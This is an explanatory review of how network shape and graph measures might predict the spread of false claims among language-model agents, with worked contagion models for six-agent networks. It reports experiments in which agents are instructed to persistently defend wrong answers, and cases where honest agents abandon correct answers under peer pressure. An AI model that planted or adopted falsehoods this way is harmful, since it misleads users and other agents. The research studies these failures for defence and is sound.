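# Do network measures predict how misinformation spreads among language-model agents?

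## What is an agent network, and how is its shape measured?

A language-model agent is a language model with a role, a task and messages to read and answer. Developers often run several together. For example, one agent drafts and another checks, or a group debates a question until its members agree. Agents take one another's messages as input, so a false claim can reach agents that never read a message from the agent that first made it. An agent network is a graph of such a group, with the agents as nodes and a link wherever one agent reads another's messages.

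Researchers who study how falsehoods spread among language-model agents usually describe the shape of the network with a word, such as chain, star, ring or "decentralised". Network science also offers numerical measures computed from the links, including degree, diameter, clustering and several kinds of centrality. Testing whether these measures predict the spread better than the words do requires exact definitions.

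### How a false claim passes from one agent to another

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the exchange in two steps. First, every agent answers a question alone, with a reason and a short memory note. Then, in each of ten further rounds, every agent receives its own previous answer and note, along with the latest answers and reasons of the agents it reads, and writes a new answer. Some agents are persistent sources, meaning they keep asserting the same claim whatever they read, because they are instructed to defend a wrong answer as their own view and rebut anyone who disagrees.

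In one of their cases, six copies of GPT-4o-mini all read one another's output, and two of them are persistent sources. The task is to judge whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. One ordinary agent begins with the correct answer, "True", and a sound explanation. A persistent source objects that the statement is misleading because it omits that energy can change form. By the fourth round the ordinary agent has changed its answer to "False", citing this omission. In the tenth round it still answers "False" and now defends "the reference answer", a phrase that appears in the persistent sources' instructions but not in its own. The agent now relays the false claim, and would appear to be an independent source to anyone reading its output.

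GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, but newer ones also adopt other agents' wrong answers. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) includes a reasoning trace from DeepSeek-V3.2, which was asked whether the film director Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the United States. Working alone, it chose Richter, the expected answer. After reading a teammate's message, it remarked that the teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then chose Wang "for consistency". The question is a poor one, since Wang is also American according to the evidence provided. The teammate had made a mistake and had not been told to mislead. Falsehoods can also enter through bad input to an honest agent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one debater's persona description contains a misleading passage.

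Experiments that use the same graph can also differ in what each agent learns about its neighbours' answers and in when agents update. In Yu and colleagues' set-up, agents send their neighbours an answer with an argument. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) give each agent only a tally, for example that 75% of its peers answered the opposite, and they update one randomly chosen agent at a time instead of all at once.

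### The graph and its labels

Let $N$ be the number of agents. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the links, with $A_{ij}=1$ if agent $i$ sends its answers to agent $j$ and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The graph is directed because $j$ may read $i$'s answers without $i$ reading $j$'s. If all linked agents read each other's answers, the matrix is symmetric and the graph can be treated as undirected.

The structure labels in common use are these:

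- In a chain, each agent exchanges messages with the one before it and the one after it. Joining the two ends makes a ring, or cycle.
- A tree has branches and no closed loops.
- A star has one hub, which exchanges messages with everyone, while the others exchange messages only with the hub.
- In a complete (fully connected) network, everyone reads everyone.
- A lattice links each agent to its nearest neighbours in a regular pattern. Rewiring a few of those links at random produces a small-world network, which keeps its tight neighbourhoods but has short routes across the whole.
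- A scale-free network has many agents with few links and a few hubs with very many, so that the share of agents with $k$ links falls off roughly as a power of $k$.
- "Centralised" and "decentralised" say loosely whether a few agents dominate the traffic.

### Measures of the whole network

The formulas below are for mutual links. The simplest measure is density, the share of possible links that exist. With $M$ links it is

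$$q = \frac{2M}{N(N-1)}.$$

The degree $k_i$ of an agent is the number of other agents it has a link to, $k_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$, and the mean degree is $\langle k\rangle = 2M/N$. Two networks with the same mean can distribute their links very differently. Degree heterogeneity captures this, and a convenient formula for it is

$$H = \frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle^2},$$

the mean of the squared degrees over the square of the mean degree. $H$ equals 1 when all agents have the same degree and grows as hubs take a larger share. Multiplying $H$ by the mean degree gives the average degree of the agent found at the end of a randomly chosen link, which in a network with hubs is well above the ordinary average.

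The shortest path between agents $i$ and $j$ is the route with the fewest links, and its length is the distance $d_{ij}$. In an agent network, this is the smallest number of rounds in which a claim could get from one to the other if every agent on the way repeated it. The diameter is the largest $d_{ij}$ in the network, so a single remote agent can raise it a good deal while hardly affecting anyone else.

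An average over all pairs is less fragile, but the plain mean distance breaks down when some agents cannot reach others, because their distance is infinite. Costa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of Complex Networks*, a survey of such measures, point out that leaving those pairs out of the average makes a fragmented network look compact. Take six agents who talk only in three separate pairs. The mean of the finite distances is 1, the same as in a complete network. Network efficiency, which Latora and Marchiori, in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, introduced, avoids the problem by averaging the reciprocals:

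$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}.$$

Two agents with no path between them contribute zero, so the three isolated pairs score 0.2, while the complete network scores 1. Latora and Marchiori designed the measure for systems in which all nodes send at the same time, so it suits agents that all post in every round. An efficient network has short routes for both falsehoods and corrections, so a high score does not mean the network is better.

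Clustering measures how far an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. If $l_i$ links exist among the $k_i$ contacts of agent $i$, then

$$C_i = \frac{2\,l_i}{k_i(k_i-1)},$$

and the network's clustering is the mean of $C_i$ over all agents. (An agent with a single contact counts as zero.) High clustering means that an agent tends to hear from people who also hear from each other, so several messages repeating a claim may have one origin. A rival definition divides three times the number of triangles by the number of connected triples. As Costa and colleagues explain, this weights every triple equally and so gives more say to agents with many links, and the two versions can return different values for one network. The coefficient is also relative. *Hierarchical characterization of complex networks* illustrates several different neighbourhoods with the same value of 1: an agent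 with two mutually linked contacts scores as high as one with five.

### Measures of one agent

Density, diameter, efficiency and average clustering describe the whole network and don't indicate where in it a falsehood starts. Centrality measures describe an individual agent's position.

Degree centrality is the agent's degree, which has two versions in a directed network. Out-degree, $\sum_j A_{ij}$, is the number of agents that read agent $i$, and measures its audience. In-degree, $\sum_j A_{ji}$, is the number of agents that agent $i$ reads, and measures its exposure. *Axioms for Centrality* (Boldi and Vigna, 2013) defines all its measures on incoming links, which suits web pages because a link resembles a vote. Measuring a falsehood's reach requires outgoing links, so the paper's formulas must be applied with every link reversed.

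Closeness centrality is the reciprocal of an agent's total distance to the others,

$$c_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j\neq i} d_{ij}},$$

so a high value means that few steps separate the agent from everyone else. It fails when some agents are out of reach, and Boldi and Vigna's remedy is harmonic centrality, $\sum_{j\neq i} 1/d_{ij}$. Averaging harmonic centrality over all agents and dividing by $N-1$ gives back the network's efficiency, so the two are one idea at two scales.

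Betweenness centrality counts how often an agent lies on the shortest routes between others. With $\sigma_{st}$ the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ the number of those that pass through $i$,

$$b_i = \frac{2}{(N-1)(N-2)}\sum_{s<t;\ s,t\neq i}\frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}.$$

Betweenness runs from 0, for an agent that no others need as a go-between, to 1, for an agent that must relay every message between others. It counts only the shortest routes, but agents that broadcast each answer to all their readers also send claims along longer ones.

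Eigenvector centrality scores an agent by the scores of its contacts:

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $A$. One can compute it by giving every agent the same score, replacing each score with the sum of the contacts' scores, rescaling, and repeating until nothing changes. An agent ranks high if its readers themselves have well-placed readers.

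Boldi and Vigna, following the sociologist Linton Freeman, observe that the centre of a star ranks first on all these measures: it has the largest degree, the smallest distances to other agents, the largest number of shortest paths passing through it and the largest eigenvector score. Comparing the hub of a star with its outer agents therefore cannot show which kind of centrality explains any difference between them. Experiments on a ring or a complete network cannot separate the measures either, because all agents in them occupy equivalent positions.

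The mean, maximum or spread of any single-agent measure across agents is a measure of the network. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use networks built around such measures, including one that maximises mean betweenness.

### Six agents, six shapes

The table applies the formulas to groups of six agents with mutual links, and the differences show up even at this size. The tree has a root with two branches, one ending in two agents and the other in one. "Hub plus ring" is a star whose five outer agents also form a ring.

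| Shape | Links | Density | Largest degree | Heterogeneity $H$ | Diameter | Efficiency | Clustering | Largest betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0.333 | 2 | 1.08 | 5 | 0.580 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Tree | 5 | 0.333 | 3 | 1.20 | 4 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.400 | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Star | 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 1.80 | 2 | 0.667 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hub plus ring | 10 | 0.667 | 5 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.833 | 0.639 | 0.25 |
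| Complete | 15 | 1.000 | 5 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 |

Each value in the efficiency column is the average of the reciprocals of the distances between all pairs of agents. In the chain, five of the fifteen pairs are one step apart, four are two steps apart, three are three steps apart, two are four steps apart and one is five steps apart. The reciprocals add up to $5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 8.7$, so the chain's efficiency is $8.7/15 = 0.580$.

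No single measure distinguishes all the network shapes. The ring and the star have the same efficiency, 0.667, although the largest degree is 2 in the ring and 5 in the star. The chain, the tree and the star have the same density, and the ring and the complete network have the same heterogeneity.

Labels such as "tree" and "ring" don't determine a network's measurements either. In graph theory, a chain and a star are both trees, so a tree of six agents can have a diameter anywhere from 2 to 5. A ring has a diameter of 3 with six agents and 50 with a hundred. Even an exact-sounding label can mislead. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency of 0.833 for the network they call a star, and an eigenvector centrality of 0.544 for its persistent source. A plain star of six agents would have an efficiency of 0.667, and its hub would have a centrality of 0.707. A hub linked to every agent in a ring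 gives 0.833 and 0.544, so their "star" almost certainly has ten links instead of the five in a true star.

Some labels are too loose to specify a network's shape. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "centralized" for networks built around a hub. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use the same word for networks of 100 agents in which every agent has 19 connections, so no agent is a hub by degree. Four of these networks have diameters from 4 to 7 and clustering from 0.59 to 0.98. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) tests a "scale-free" network of six agents. In a connected network of that size, degrees can range only from 1 to 5, which is too narrow a range to show a power law. "Scale-free" can therefore mean at most that some agents have more links than others.

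### What studies count as spread

Studies also differ in which outcome they record. The most direct outcome is the share of agents that hold the false claim after each round. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this share $S(t)$ and defines false consensus as $S(t)$ staying above a preset threshold for a set number of rounds. An agent counts as holding the claim if its output repeats or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) also tracks the fraction of affected agents, over five rounds with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

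Yu and colleagues instead measure accuracy, averaged over the ordinary agents. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question always matches the planted claim, but on a multiple-choice question an agent may choose a third option or may have been wrong before reading anything. Their agents answered only about 64% of the commonsense questions correctly at the start, so the drop from that level is a better measure of the effect than the final score alone.

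A group can also be classified by its majority answer. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) records whether the majority ends on the truth, on the planted decoy or on neither. In its discussions with false testimony, talking mainly turned undecided groups into groups with a decoy majority, and the share of groups with such a majority rose by 15.83 percentage points. An average over agents can miss this, since a small shift in a divided group can flip its majority.

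Mehdizadeh and Hilbert record the time to consensus, which is the number of steps until all agents hold the same opinion. A network may converge quickly on the truth, so one can infer little about misinformation from this time without also knowing which opinion won. The critical fraction is the smallest share of persistent sources that overturns what a population has settled on. Experimenters have to repeat the run with more and more of these sources to find it. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) scores how badly agents distort a news item as they rewrite it and pass it on, on a scale from factual error through "lie" to "propaganda". This score can be high even if no agent believes the rewritten item.

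### Falsehoods, harmful content, opinions and conventions

A falsehood is a claim that contradicts an outside standard, whether a fact, a calculation or a document. *From Spark to Fire* distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict the truth or an agreed reference, from faithfulness errors, in which a later step relies on premises that the earlier material does not support. In either case, an agent can check the claim against something, even if only its own training.

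Harmful content is material that a model's safety training teaches it to refuse or reject, such as instructions for a crime or a demeaning stereotype. Models resist it because of that training rather than their knowledge, and this resistance can be much stronger than their resistance to factual errors. Yu and colleagues planted both factual errors and stereotypes, using the same model and the same five network structures. The ordinary agents' accuracy fell in every structure with factual errors but stayed above 99% with stereotypes. A finding about how "malicious information" spreads could therefore hold for only one of these two kinds of content.

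Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents give opinions, such as whether they value green energy or would support mandatory vaccination. These questions have no right answer, so an agent that yields to its peers has not made an error. Conventions are even more arbitrary, since a population can use any name for an object as long as everyone agrees on it. Copying the majority is a sensible way to settle a convention, but it is dangerous when the question is factual. A network that settles conventions quickly may therefore also lock in mistakes, though it may not if agents hold on to facts they know.

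Researchers nevertheless apply results from one kind of network to another. For example, *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes misinformation among agents as mirroring "informational cascades and complex contagion in human networks". In complex contagion, people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. The comparison may well be right, but evidence about people adopting behaviours does not establish that misinformation spreads the same way among language models judging facts.

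### What a measure must do to beat a label

If an experiment tests one ring, one star and one complete network, the three labels will fit the results perfectly, whatever the outcomes are, because each label has only one outcome to match. A graph measure cannot improve on that fit, so it can only do better than the labels at prediction.

Network measures could predict differences between networks that share a label. Two of the networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert class as decentralised have the same diameter and the same number of links per agent, but clustering is 0.01 in one and 0.18 in the other. If a falsehood reliably spreads further in one of them, the difference in clustering may explain why, since both have the same label. Measures of a single agent's position can be tested in a similar way within one graph. Moving the persistent source from the end of a chain to the middle changes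 its closeness and betweenness but not the network's label.

The other way is to correctly order networks whose labels give no order, such as "ring" and "star". Here the measures give different predictions. If efficiency governs the spread, misinformation should spread similarly among six agents in a ring and six in a star. If the largest degree governs it, the star should behave like the complete network, and if density does, the star should behave like the chain.

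Experiments that compare a few standard network shapes rarely show which measure predicts spread, because changing the shape changes several measures at once. Costa and colleagues warn that network measures are often correlated and that no mathematical procedure identifies the best ones. Researchers have to choose measures based on what they know about the process running over the links, in this case how an agent responds when some of the agents it reads repeat a falsehood.

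## Why would the shape of a network change how far a falsehood spreads?

A hub, a short path or a tight cluster can help or hinder a falsehood's spread, depending on the agents' response function. This function, $f(m,k)$, is the probability that an agent adopts a claim when $m$ of its $k$ contacts hold it. Researchers worked out the main cases for diseases, computer viruses and human opinions, so their conclusions are still hypotheses for agent networks.

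### Simple contagion and the largest eigenvalue

In simple contagion, each contact that holds a claim has an independent chance $\beta$ of passing it on in a round, which gives $f(m,k)=1-(1-\beta)^m$. Contacts that don't hold the claim have no effect. In the version used here, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability $\delta$ in each round, perhaps after rereading a source document, and may adopt it again later.

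Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. While few agents hold it, the chance of getting it from two contacts at once is negligible, so

$$p_i(t+1) \approx (1-\delta)\,p_i(t) + \beta\sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j(t).$$

In the long run, each repetition of this step multiplies the probabilities by $1-\delta+\beta\lambda_1$. Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, the same number that appears in the definition of eigenvector centrality. The claim grows if this factor is above 1, which happens when

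$$\frac{\beta}{\delta} > \frac{1}{\lambda_1}.$$

The right-hand side is the epidemic threshold, which *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines as the value below which the item dies out exponentially and above which it persists. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) traces the condition to a 2003 paper by Wang, Chakrabarti and colleagues, and calls it striking that the threshold depends on this one number and not on any local detail.

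For six agents with mutual links, $\lambda_1$ is 1.80 in a chain, 2 in a ring, 2.24 in a star and 5 in a complete network, so the thresholds are 0.555, 0.500, 0.447 and 0.200. If a contact passes on the claim with probability 0.10 per round and an agent drops it with probability 0.25, the ratio is 0.4. That exceeds only the complete network's threshold, so the claim should persist there and die out in the other three.

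The eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with each step. In a ring, every agent has two onward links, so the number doubles. In the star, a claim that leaves the hub can return two steps later through any of the five outer agents, so the number grows by a factor of 5 every two steps, or $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ per step. The gap widens as agents are added. With 100 agents, the ring's eigenvalue is still 2, but the star's is 9.95 and the complete network's is 99.

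The eigenvalue always lies between the mean degree and the largest degree. Hubs can push it well above the mean, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed how strong this effect can be. They modelled computer viruses and grouped the nodes by degree. A node with many links is more likely to catch an infection, and once infected it has more neighbours to pass it to. Degree thus enters twice, and for small outbreaks their equations give an approximate threshold of

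$$\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle} = \frac{1}{H\langle k\rangle},$$

where $H$ is the degree heterogeneity. In an infinitely large scale-free network of the kind they studied, $\langle k^2\rangle$ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so an infection with any transmission rate can persist.

An infection can persist even when very few nodes carry it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani estimate the infected share as $2e^{-1/(mr)}$, where $r$ is the ratio of transmission to recovery and $m$ is half the mean degree. With a mean degree of 6 and $r=0.05$, about 0.25% of nodes are infected. The same infection would die out in a network where every node has six links, because $r$ would have to exceed about 0.167 for it to persist. Hubs can therefore keep a claim circulating at a very low level when it would disappear from a network with evenly distributed links.

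For the threshold to vanish, degrees must also have no upper limit. In a companion paper, *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani find a nonzero threshold for networks in which very large degrees are exponentially rare. Agent networks are finite, so the result indicates that hubs make persistence easier but doesn't provide a usable threshold. The degree formula is also approximate. It gives a threshold of 0.333 for the six-agent star instead of 0.447, because it assumes that agents link at random, while the outer agents of a star link only to the hub.

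*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) makes the stronger proposal that for every published virus model, the network affects the threshold only through $\lambda_1$, with a constant that depends on the model. But *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* finds no sharp threshold in rings or stars for infections that a node can catch only once. On a ring, the infection has to get past each node in turn, and one failure on each side ends it. If each node infects its neighbour with probability 0.6, the infection travels only $0.6/0.4=1.5$ nodes on average in each direction. It therefore reaches about four nodes in total, even in a ring of a thousand, although $\beta\lambda_1=1.2$ would suggest an outbreak. An agent that remembers seeing through a claim may resemble this case more than the one with repeated infection.

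Persistent sources never recover, so the falsehood cannot disappear from the network while one is present. The threshold then only distinguishes a claim that stays near its source from one that would survive without it.

How fast a claim spreads depends more on the distance between agents than on the eigenvalue. When an agent can pick up the claim from a single contact, the claim travels by the shortest available route, so long links across the network speed it up. Clustering slows it down, because when an agent's contacts all read one another, many of the messages carrying the claim go to agents that already hold it.

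### When an agent weighs the share of its contacts

In complex contagion, also called threshold contagion, one adopter is often not enough to persuade an agent. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a model in which an agent with $k$ contacts adopts once a fraction $\phi$ of them have adopted, and never goes back. Contacts that haven't adopted count against the claim because they lower the fraction.

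A single adopter can tip an agent only if $1/k \geq \phi$, so only agents with at most $1/\phi$ contacts can start a chain of adoptions from a single source. Watts calls them vulnerable. A small seed can grow into a large cascade if the vulnerable agents connect to one another across much of the network. On random networks, his condition is

$$\sum_k k(k-1)\,v_k\,p_k > \langle k\rangle,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of agents with degree $k$ and $v_k$ is the probability that such an agent is vulnerable. The factor $k(k-1)$ increases with degree because well-connected agents offer more onward routes. But $v_k$ falls with degree, because each contact's vote counts for less. Cascades therefore need a network that is neither too sparse nor too dense. With $\phi=0.18$, agents with up to five contacts are vulnerable, and Watts found that cascades were possible only for mean degrees between about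 1 and 6.

Watts simulated a 1,000-node network just inside the upper limit of this range and triggered it 1,000 times. One attempt caused a cascade that covered practically the entire network, and all the others died out. A dense network of agents that responded this way could contain planted falsehoods in hundreds of tests and still spread a later one to almost every agent.

In the six-agent networks, the model nearly reverses the ordering from simple contagion. Suppose $\phi=0.25$ and one agent holds the claim at the start. In a chain or a ring, each agent has at most two contacts, so one adopter is at least half of them and the claim reaches everyone. In the complete network, each agent has five contacts, so one adopter is only a fifth of them and nobody else adopts. In the star, a claim that starts at the hub reaches everyone, because the hub is each outer agent's only contact. If it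 starts at an outer agent, it does not spread, because that agent is only one of the hub's five contacts.

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, points out that simple contagion and threshold cascades have the same critical value, $1/\langle k\rangle$, when degrees are roughly equal. Simple contagion spreads when its transmission rate is above this value, and threshold cascades occur when $\phi$ is below it. Adding links lowers the value, which makes simple contagion easier and threshold cascades harder.

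In Watts's model, networks with very unequal degrees are less susceptible to a falsehood that begins at a random agent than networks with the same mean degree but more equal degrees. The agents that are easy to tip have too few contacts to pass it far, and the hubs are hard to tip. However, near the limits of the cascade range, the best-connected agent is more likely than an average one to trigger a cascade, by a factor of roughly its degree divided by the mean degree. Unequal degrees can therefore protect against accidental errors but make a deliberate attack on the hub more effective.

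### When an agent needs two sources: the dispute over clustering

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, study agents that adopt only when a certain number of their contacts have adopted, regardless of how many contacts they have. Each contact counts once, even if it repeats the same claim ten times. Centola and Macy expect such thresholds partly because a surprising story is more credible when several people tell it, since it is then less likely to be one person's invention. A source that repeats a claim in every round would not persuade these agents on its own, but it could succeed once another agent began to relay the claim.

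In a hypothetical network, sixteen agents numbered 1 to 16 form a ring. Each is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and adopts a false claim when two of its four contacts have adopted it. Agents 1 and 2 start with the claim.

1. In the first round, agent 3 hears the claim from both 1 and 2, and adopts it. On the other side, agent 16 does the same.
2. In the second round, agent 4 hears it from 2 and 3, and agent 15 hears it from 16 and 1.
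3. The claim keeps moving one agent per round in each direction and reaches all sixteen after seven rounds.

The spread depends on clustering. The ring's clustering coefficient is 0.5, and agent 4 hears the claim twice because its contacts 2 and 3 are in contact with each other. In simple contagion, one of those two messages would be redundant.

Suppose one end of the link between 2 and 4 is moved, so that the link joins 2 and 9 on the far side. If one contact is enough for adoption, this shortcut lets the claim reach everyone in three rounds instead of four. If agents need two contacts, agent 9 does not adopt the claim when it hears it from 2 alone. Agent 4 has lost its link to 2 and hears the claim only from 3, so the clockwise spread stops there. The claim then has to reach the remaining agents from the other direction, and the full spread takes eleven rounds instead of seven. If the link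 between 1 and 15 is also moved, to join 1 and 12, the claim stops after reaching four of the sixteen agents.

Centola and Macy explain the difference by the width of a bridge, which is the number of links between one neighbourhood and the next. In a ring where each agent has $z$ contacts, the bridge between adjacent neighbourhoods has $z(z+2)/8$ links. A claim that an agent adopts only after $a$ of its contacts have adopted it needs a bridge of $a(a+1)/2$ links. For $z=4$ and $a=2$, both numbers are 3, so the bridge is just wide enough. For $z=10$, the bridge has 15 links and the claim still needs only 3. Some random rewiring can then speed up even this kind of contagion, but too much stops it. A later review, *Complex contagions* (2022), adds that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because they are clustered.

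The average clustering coefficient is only a rough guide to bridge width. A network of tight groups, with a single link between one group and the next, has high clustering but narrow bridges. A claim that agents accept only after hearing it from two sources would spread through one group but not to the next.

Centola and Macy's ring analysis assumes that agents never adopt below the threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, relax this assumption. Their agents normally need to hear from two adopters, but occasionally adopt after hearing from one, with probability $q$ per round. The paper compares a ring with four contacts per agent to a network with the same mean degree that keeps only the links between immediate neighbours and replaces the others with random long links.

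On the original ring, the claim needs about $n/2$ rounds to reach all $n$ agents. On the rewired network, it takes about $1/q$ rounds to cross each gap between neighbours, and slowly builds unbroken stretches of adopters. When a stretch is long enough, two of its long links are likely to end at the same distant agent, which then hears from two adopters, and the claim starts spreading from there as well. Eckles and colleagues prove that the total time is of order $\sqrt n/q$, apart from slowly growing factors, which is less than $n/2$ in large networks if $q$ is well above $1/\sqrt n$. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the rewired network was faster once $q$ exceeded 0.0074, so fewer than one exception in a hundred was enough to reverse the conclusion about clustering.

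The reversal needs enough long links. Eckles and colleagues found that rewiring fewer than about $\sqrt n$ links slows the spread, because the gaps cause delays and there are too few long links to make up for them. The reversal also needs a large network. As a rough guide, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.03 for a thousand agents and 0.1 for a hundred, so small groups need more frequent exceptions. The theorems apply in the limit of many agents, so they don't guarantee the reversal in a group of six.

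Eckles and colleagues have the better argument about people, since the field studies they cite find a substantial chance of adoption after contact with a single adopter. *Long ties across networks accelerate the spread of social contagions* (2024), a research briefing on the published version of their paper, describes the result as contrary to previous thinking. Language-model agents don't seem to strictly require more than one contact either, since the DeepSeek-V3.2 agent that switched to the film director its teammate named did so after one message. If such cases are common, high clustering should slow a falsehood in a large agent network. Clustering could still help a falsehood spread in a small group whose members rarely change their answer because of one other member.

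### Averaging, and what an agent already knows

The models so far treat belief as all or nothing. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974, an agent's opinion is a number, here its degree of belief in the falsehood, from 0 to 1. In each round every agent replaces its belief with a weighted average of its own and its contacts' beliefs, and the weights never change, as Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, explains:

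$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij}=1.$$

Suppose that all agents give the same weight to their own belief and divide the rest equally among their contacts. In a connected undirected network they converge on

$$x_\infty=\frac{\sum_i k_i\,x_i(0)}{\sum_i k_i},$$

so each agent's influence on the outcome is proportional to its degree. To see why, weight every agent's belief by its degree. Whatever one end of a link gains from the exchange, the other end then loses, so the weighted average stays constant from round to round and must equal the final consensus.

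In the six-agent star, the degrees add up to 10 and the hub's degree is 5, so the hub has half the weight in the final opinion and each outer agent has a tenth. If the hub begins with full belief in the falsehood and the others with none, all six end at 0.5. If one outer agent begins with it instead, they all end at 0.1. In a ring or a complete network of six agents, each agent has a weight of one sixth.

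The hub's exact share depends on the weighting rule. If agents count themselves as one more contact, its share in the star falls to 0.375. Agents must also give some weight to their own beliefs, as *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) mentions in a footnote on convergence. Otherwise, the hub and the outer agents would swap beliefs forever.

This result holds for an initial mistake, when the agent that made it updates its belief like the others. A persistent source keeps its belief at 1, and in every connected network all the other agents eventually reach 1 too. Their beliefs can't settle any lower, because the agent with the lowest belief would have to equal the average of its contacts. Its contacts would then all have the same low belief, as would their contacts, and so on until the source, which contradicts the source's belief of 1.

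Under pure averaging, then, the network's shape determines only how fast a persistent source brings the other agents to its belief, but the difference in speed can be large. Consider a star network with one persistent source, where the other agents start at 0 and give half the weight to their own current belief. If the source is the hub, the others reach 0.5 after one round and 0.999 after ten. If the source is an outer agent, the others' mean belief is only about 0.40 after ten rounds and passes 0.5 in the fourteenth. In an experiment that stops after ten rounds, as Yu and colleagues' does, this difference in speed could look like a difference in the final outcome.

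Friedkin and Johnsen's model keeps agents attached to their initial opinions. With a weight $\alpha$ on social influence, their equation becomes

$$x_i(t+1)=\alpha\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-\alpha)\,x_i(0).$$

DeGroot's model is the limiting case as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The anchor $x_i(0)$ is a plausible stand-in for what a language model knows from its training and can still use in every round. Such anchors can prevent consensus (*Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents*, 2017). The network's shape then affects where beliefs end up as well as how fast they get there.

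In the star with one persistent source, all other agents know that the claim is false, so their anchor is 0. They give half the weight to this knowledge and half to the mean belief of their contacts ($\alpha=0.5$).

If the source is the hub, each outer agent has no other contact, and its belief settles at

$$x=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot 1=0.50.$$

If the source is an outer agent (a leaf), call the hub's belief $h$ and that of the four other leaves $l$. The hub averages over one source and four honest leaves, while the leaves hear only the hub:

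$$h=\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1+4l}{5}, \qquad l=\tfrac12 h.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $h=0.1+0.2h$, so $h=0.125$ and $l=0.0625$. The mean over the five ordinary agents is $(0.125+4\times0.0625)/5=0.075$. Moving the source from a leaf to the hub of the same network makes its effect nearly seven times as large.

The source's degree alone doesn't explain this difference. In a complete network, a source also has five readers, but each of them also reads four honest agents, and their belief settles at only 0.167. A source at the hub of a star has more influence because its readers read no one else. The six-agent chain shows the same effect. Its two middle agents have the highest closeness and betweenness, and a source at either position leaves the other agents with a mean belief of 0.163. The mean is slightly higher, at 0.174, when the source is second from the end, because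 the end agent then reads only the source. When the source is at the end, the mean is 0.073.

Clustering has a small effect here. If all agents have the same degree, triangles make a source slightly less influential, because some of its influence travels back to the source, where it has no effect.

These figures depend on how firmly agents hold on to their knowledge. If the anchor gets only a tenth of the weight, the star's values rise to 0.90 for a source at the hub and 0.47 for one on a leaf. The figures are also degrees of belief, whereas most experiments record answers. Agents that always gave the answer they found more likely would make no errors at a belief of 0.075, and at 0.50 they would find both answers equally likely.

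### Where the models conflict

The next table gives results for six agents. The threshold column uses $\phi=0.25$ and a single initial adopter, who is included in the counts. The last column gives the mean belief of the five ordinary agents in the anchored model when each puts half the weight on its own knowledge.

| Shape | Largest eigenvalue | Epidemic threshold | Adopters under fractional threshold | Mean belief with anchors |
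|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 0.555 | 6 | 0.073 to 0.174, depending on the source's place |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.500 | 6 | 0.146 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.447 | 6 from the hub, 1 from a leaf | 0.500 from the hub, 0.075 from a leaf |
| Complete | 5.00 | 0.200 | 1 | 0.167 |

The complete network is the most vulnerable shape under simple contagion and the least vulnerable under the fractional threshold. In the anchored model, when the source is placed at random in the star, the other agents average 0.146, the same as in the ring. An experiment that averaged over source positions would therefore show no difference between the star and the ring.

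A measure can therefore be right for agent networks in general only if their agents respond in the same way. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) found that agents deciding whether to share a post followed neither a pure fraction rule nor a pure count rule, so the available measurements don't support a single textbook rule. The table below shows what each model predicts.

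| Model | Measure it favours | More links per agent | Clustering | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | Largest eigenvalue for persistence, distance for speed | Help the claim | Slows it | Lower the threshold |
| Fractional threshold (Watts) | Degrees, and how well the low-degree agents connect | Hinder it once the network is connected | Can keep it out of closed groups | Hard to tip, but strong as starting points |
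| Threshold of two or more sources (Centola and Macy) | Bridge width, roughly tracked by clustering | Help it | Helps it, unless agents sometimes yield to one source (Eckles and colleagues) | Easy to tip, because they hear from many |
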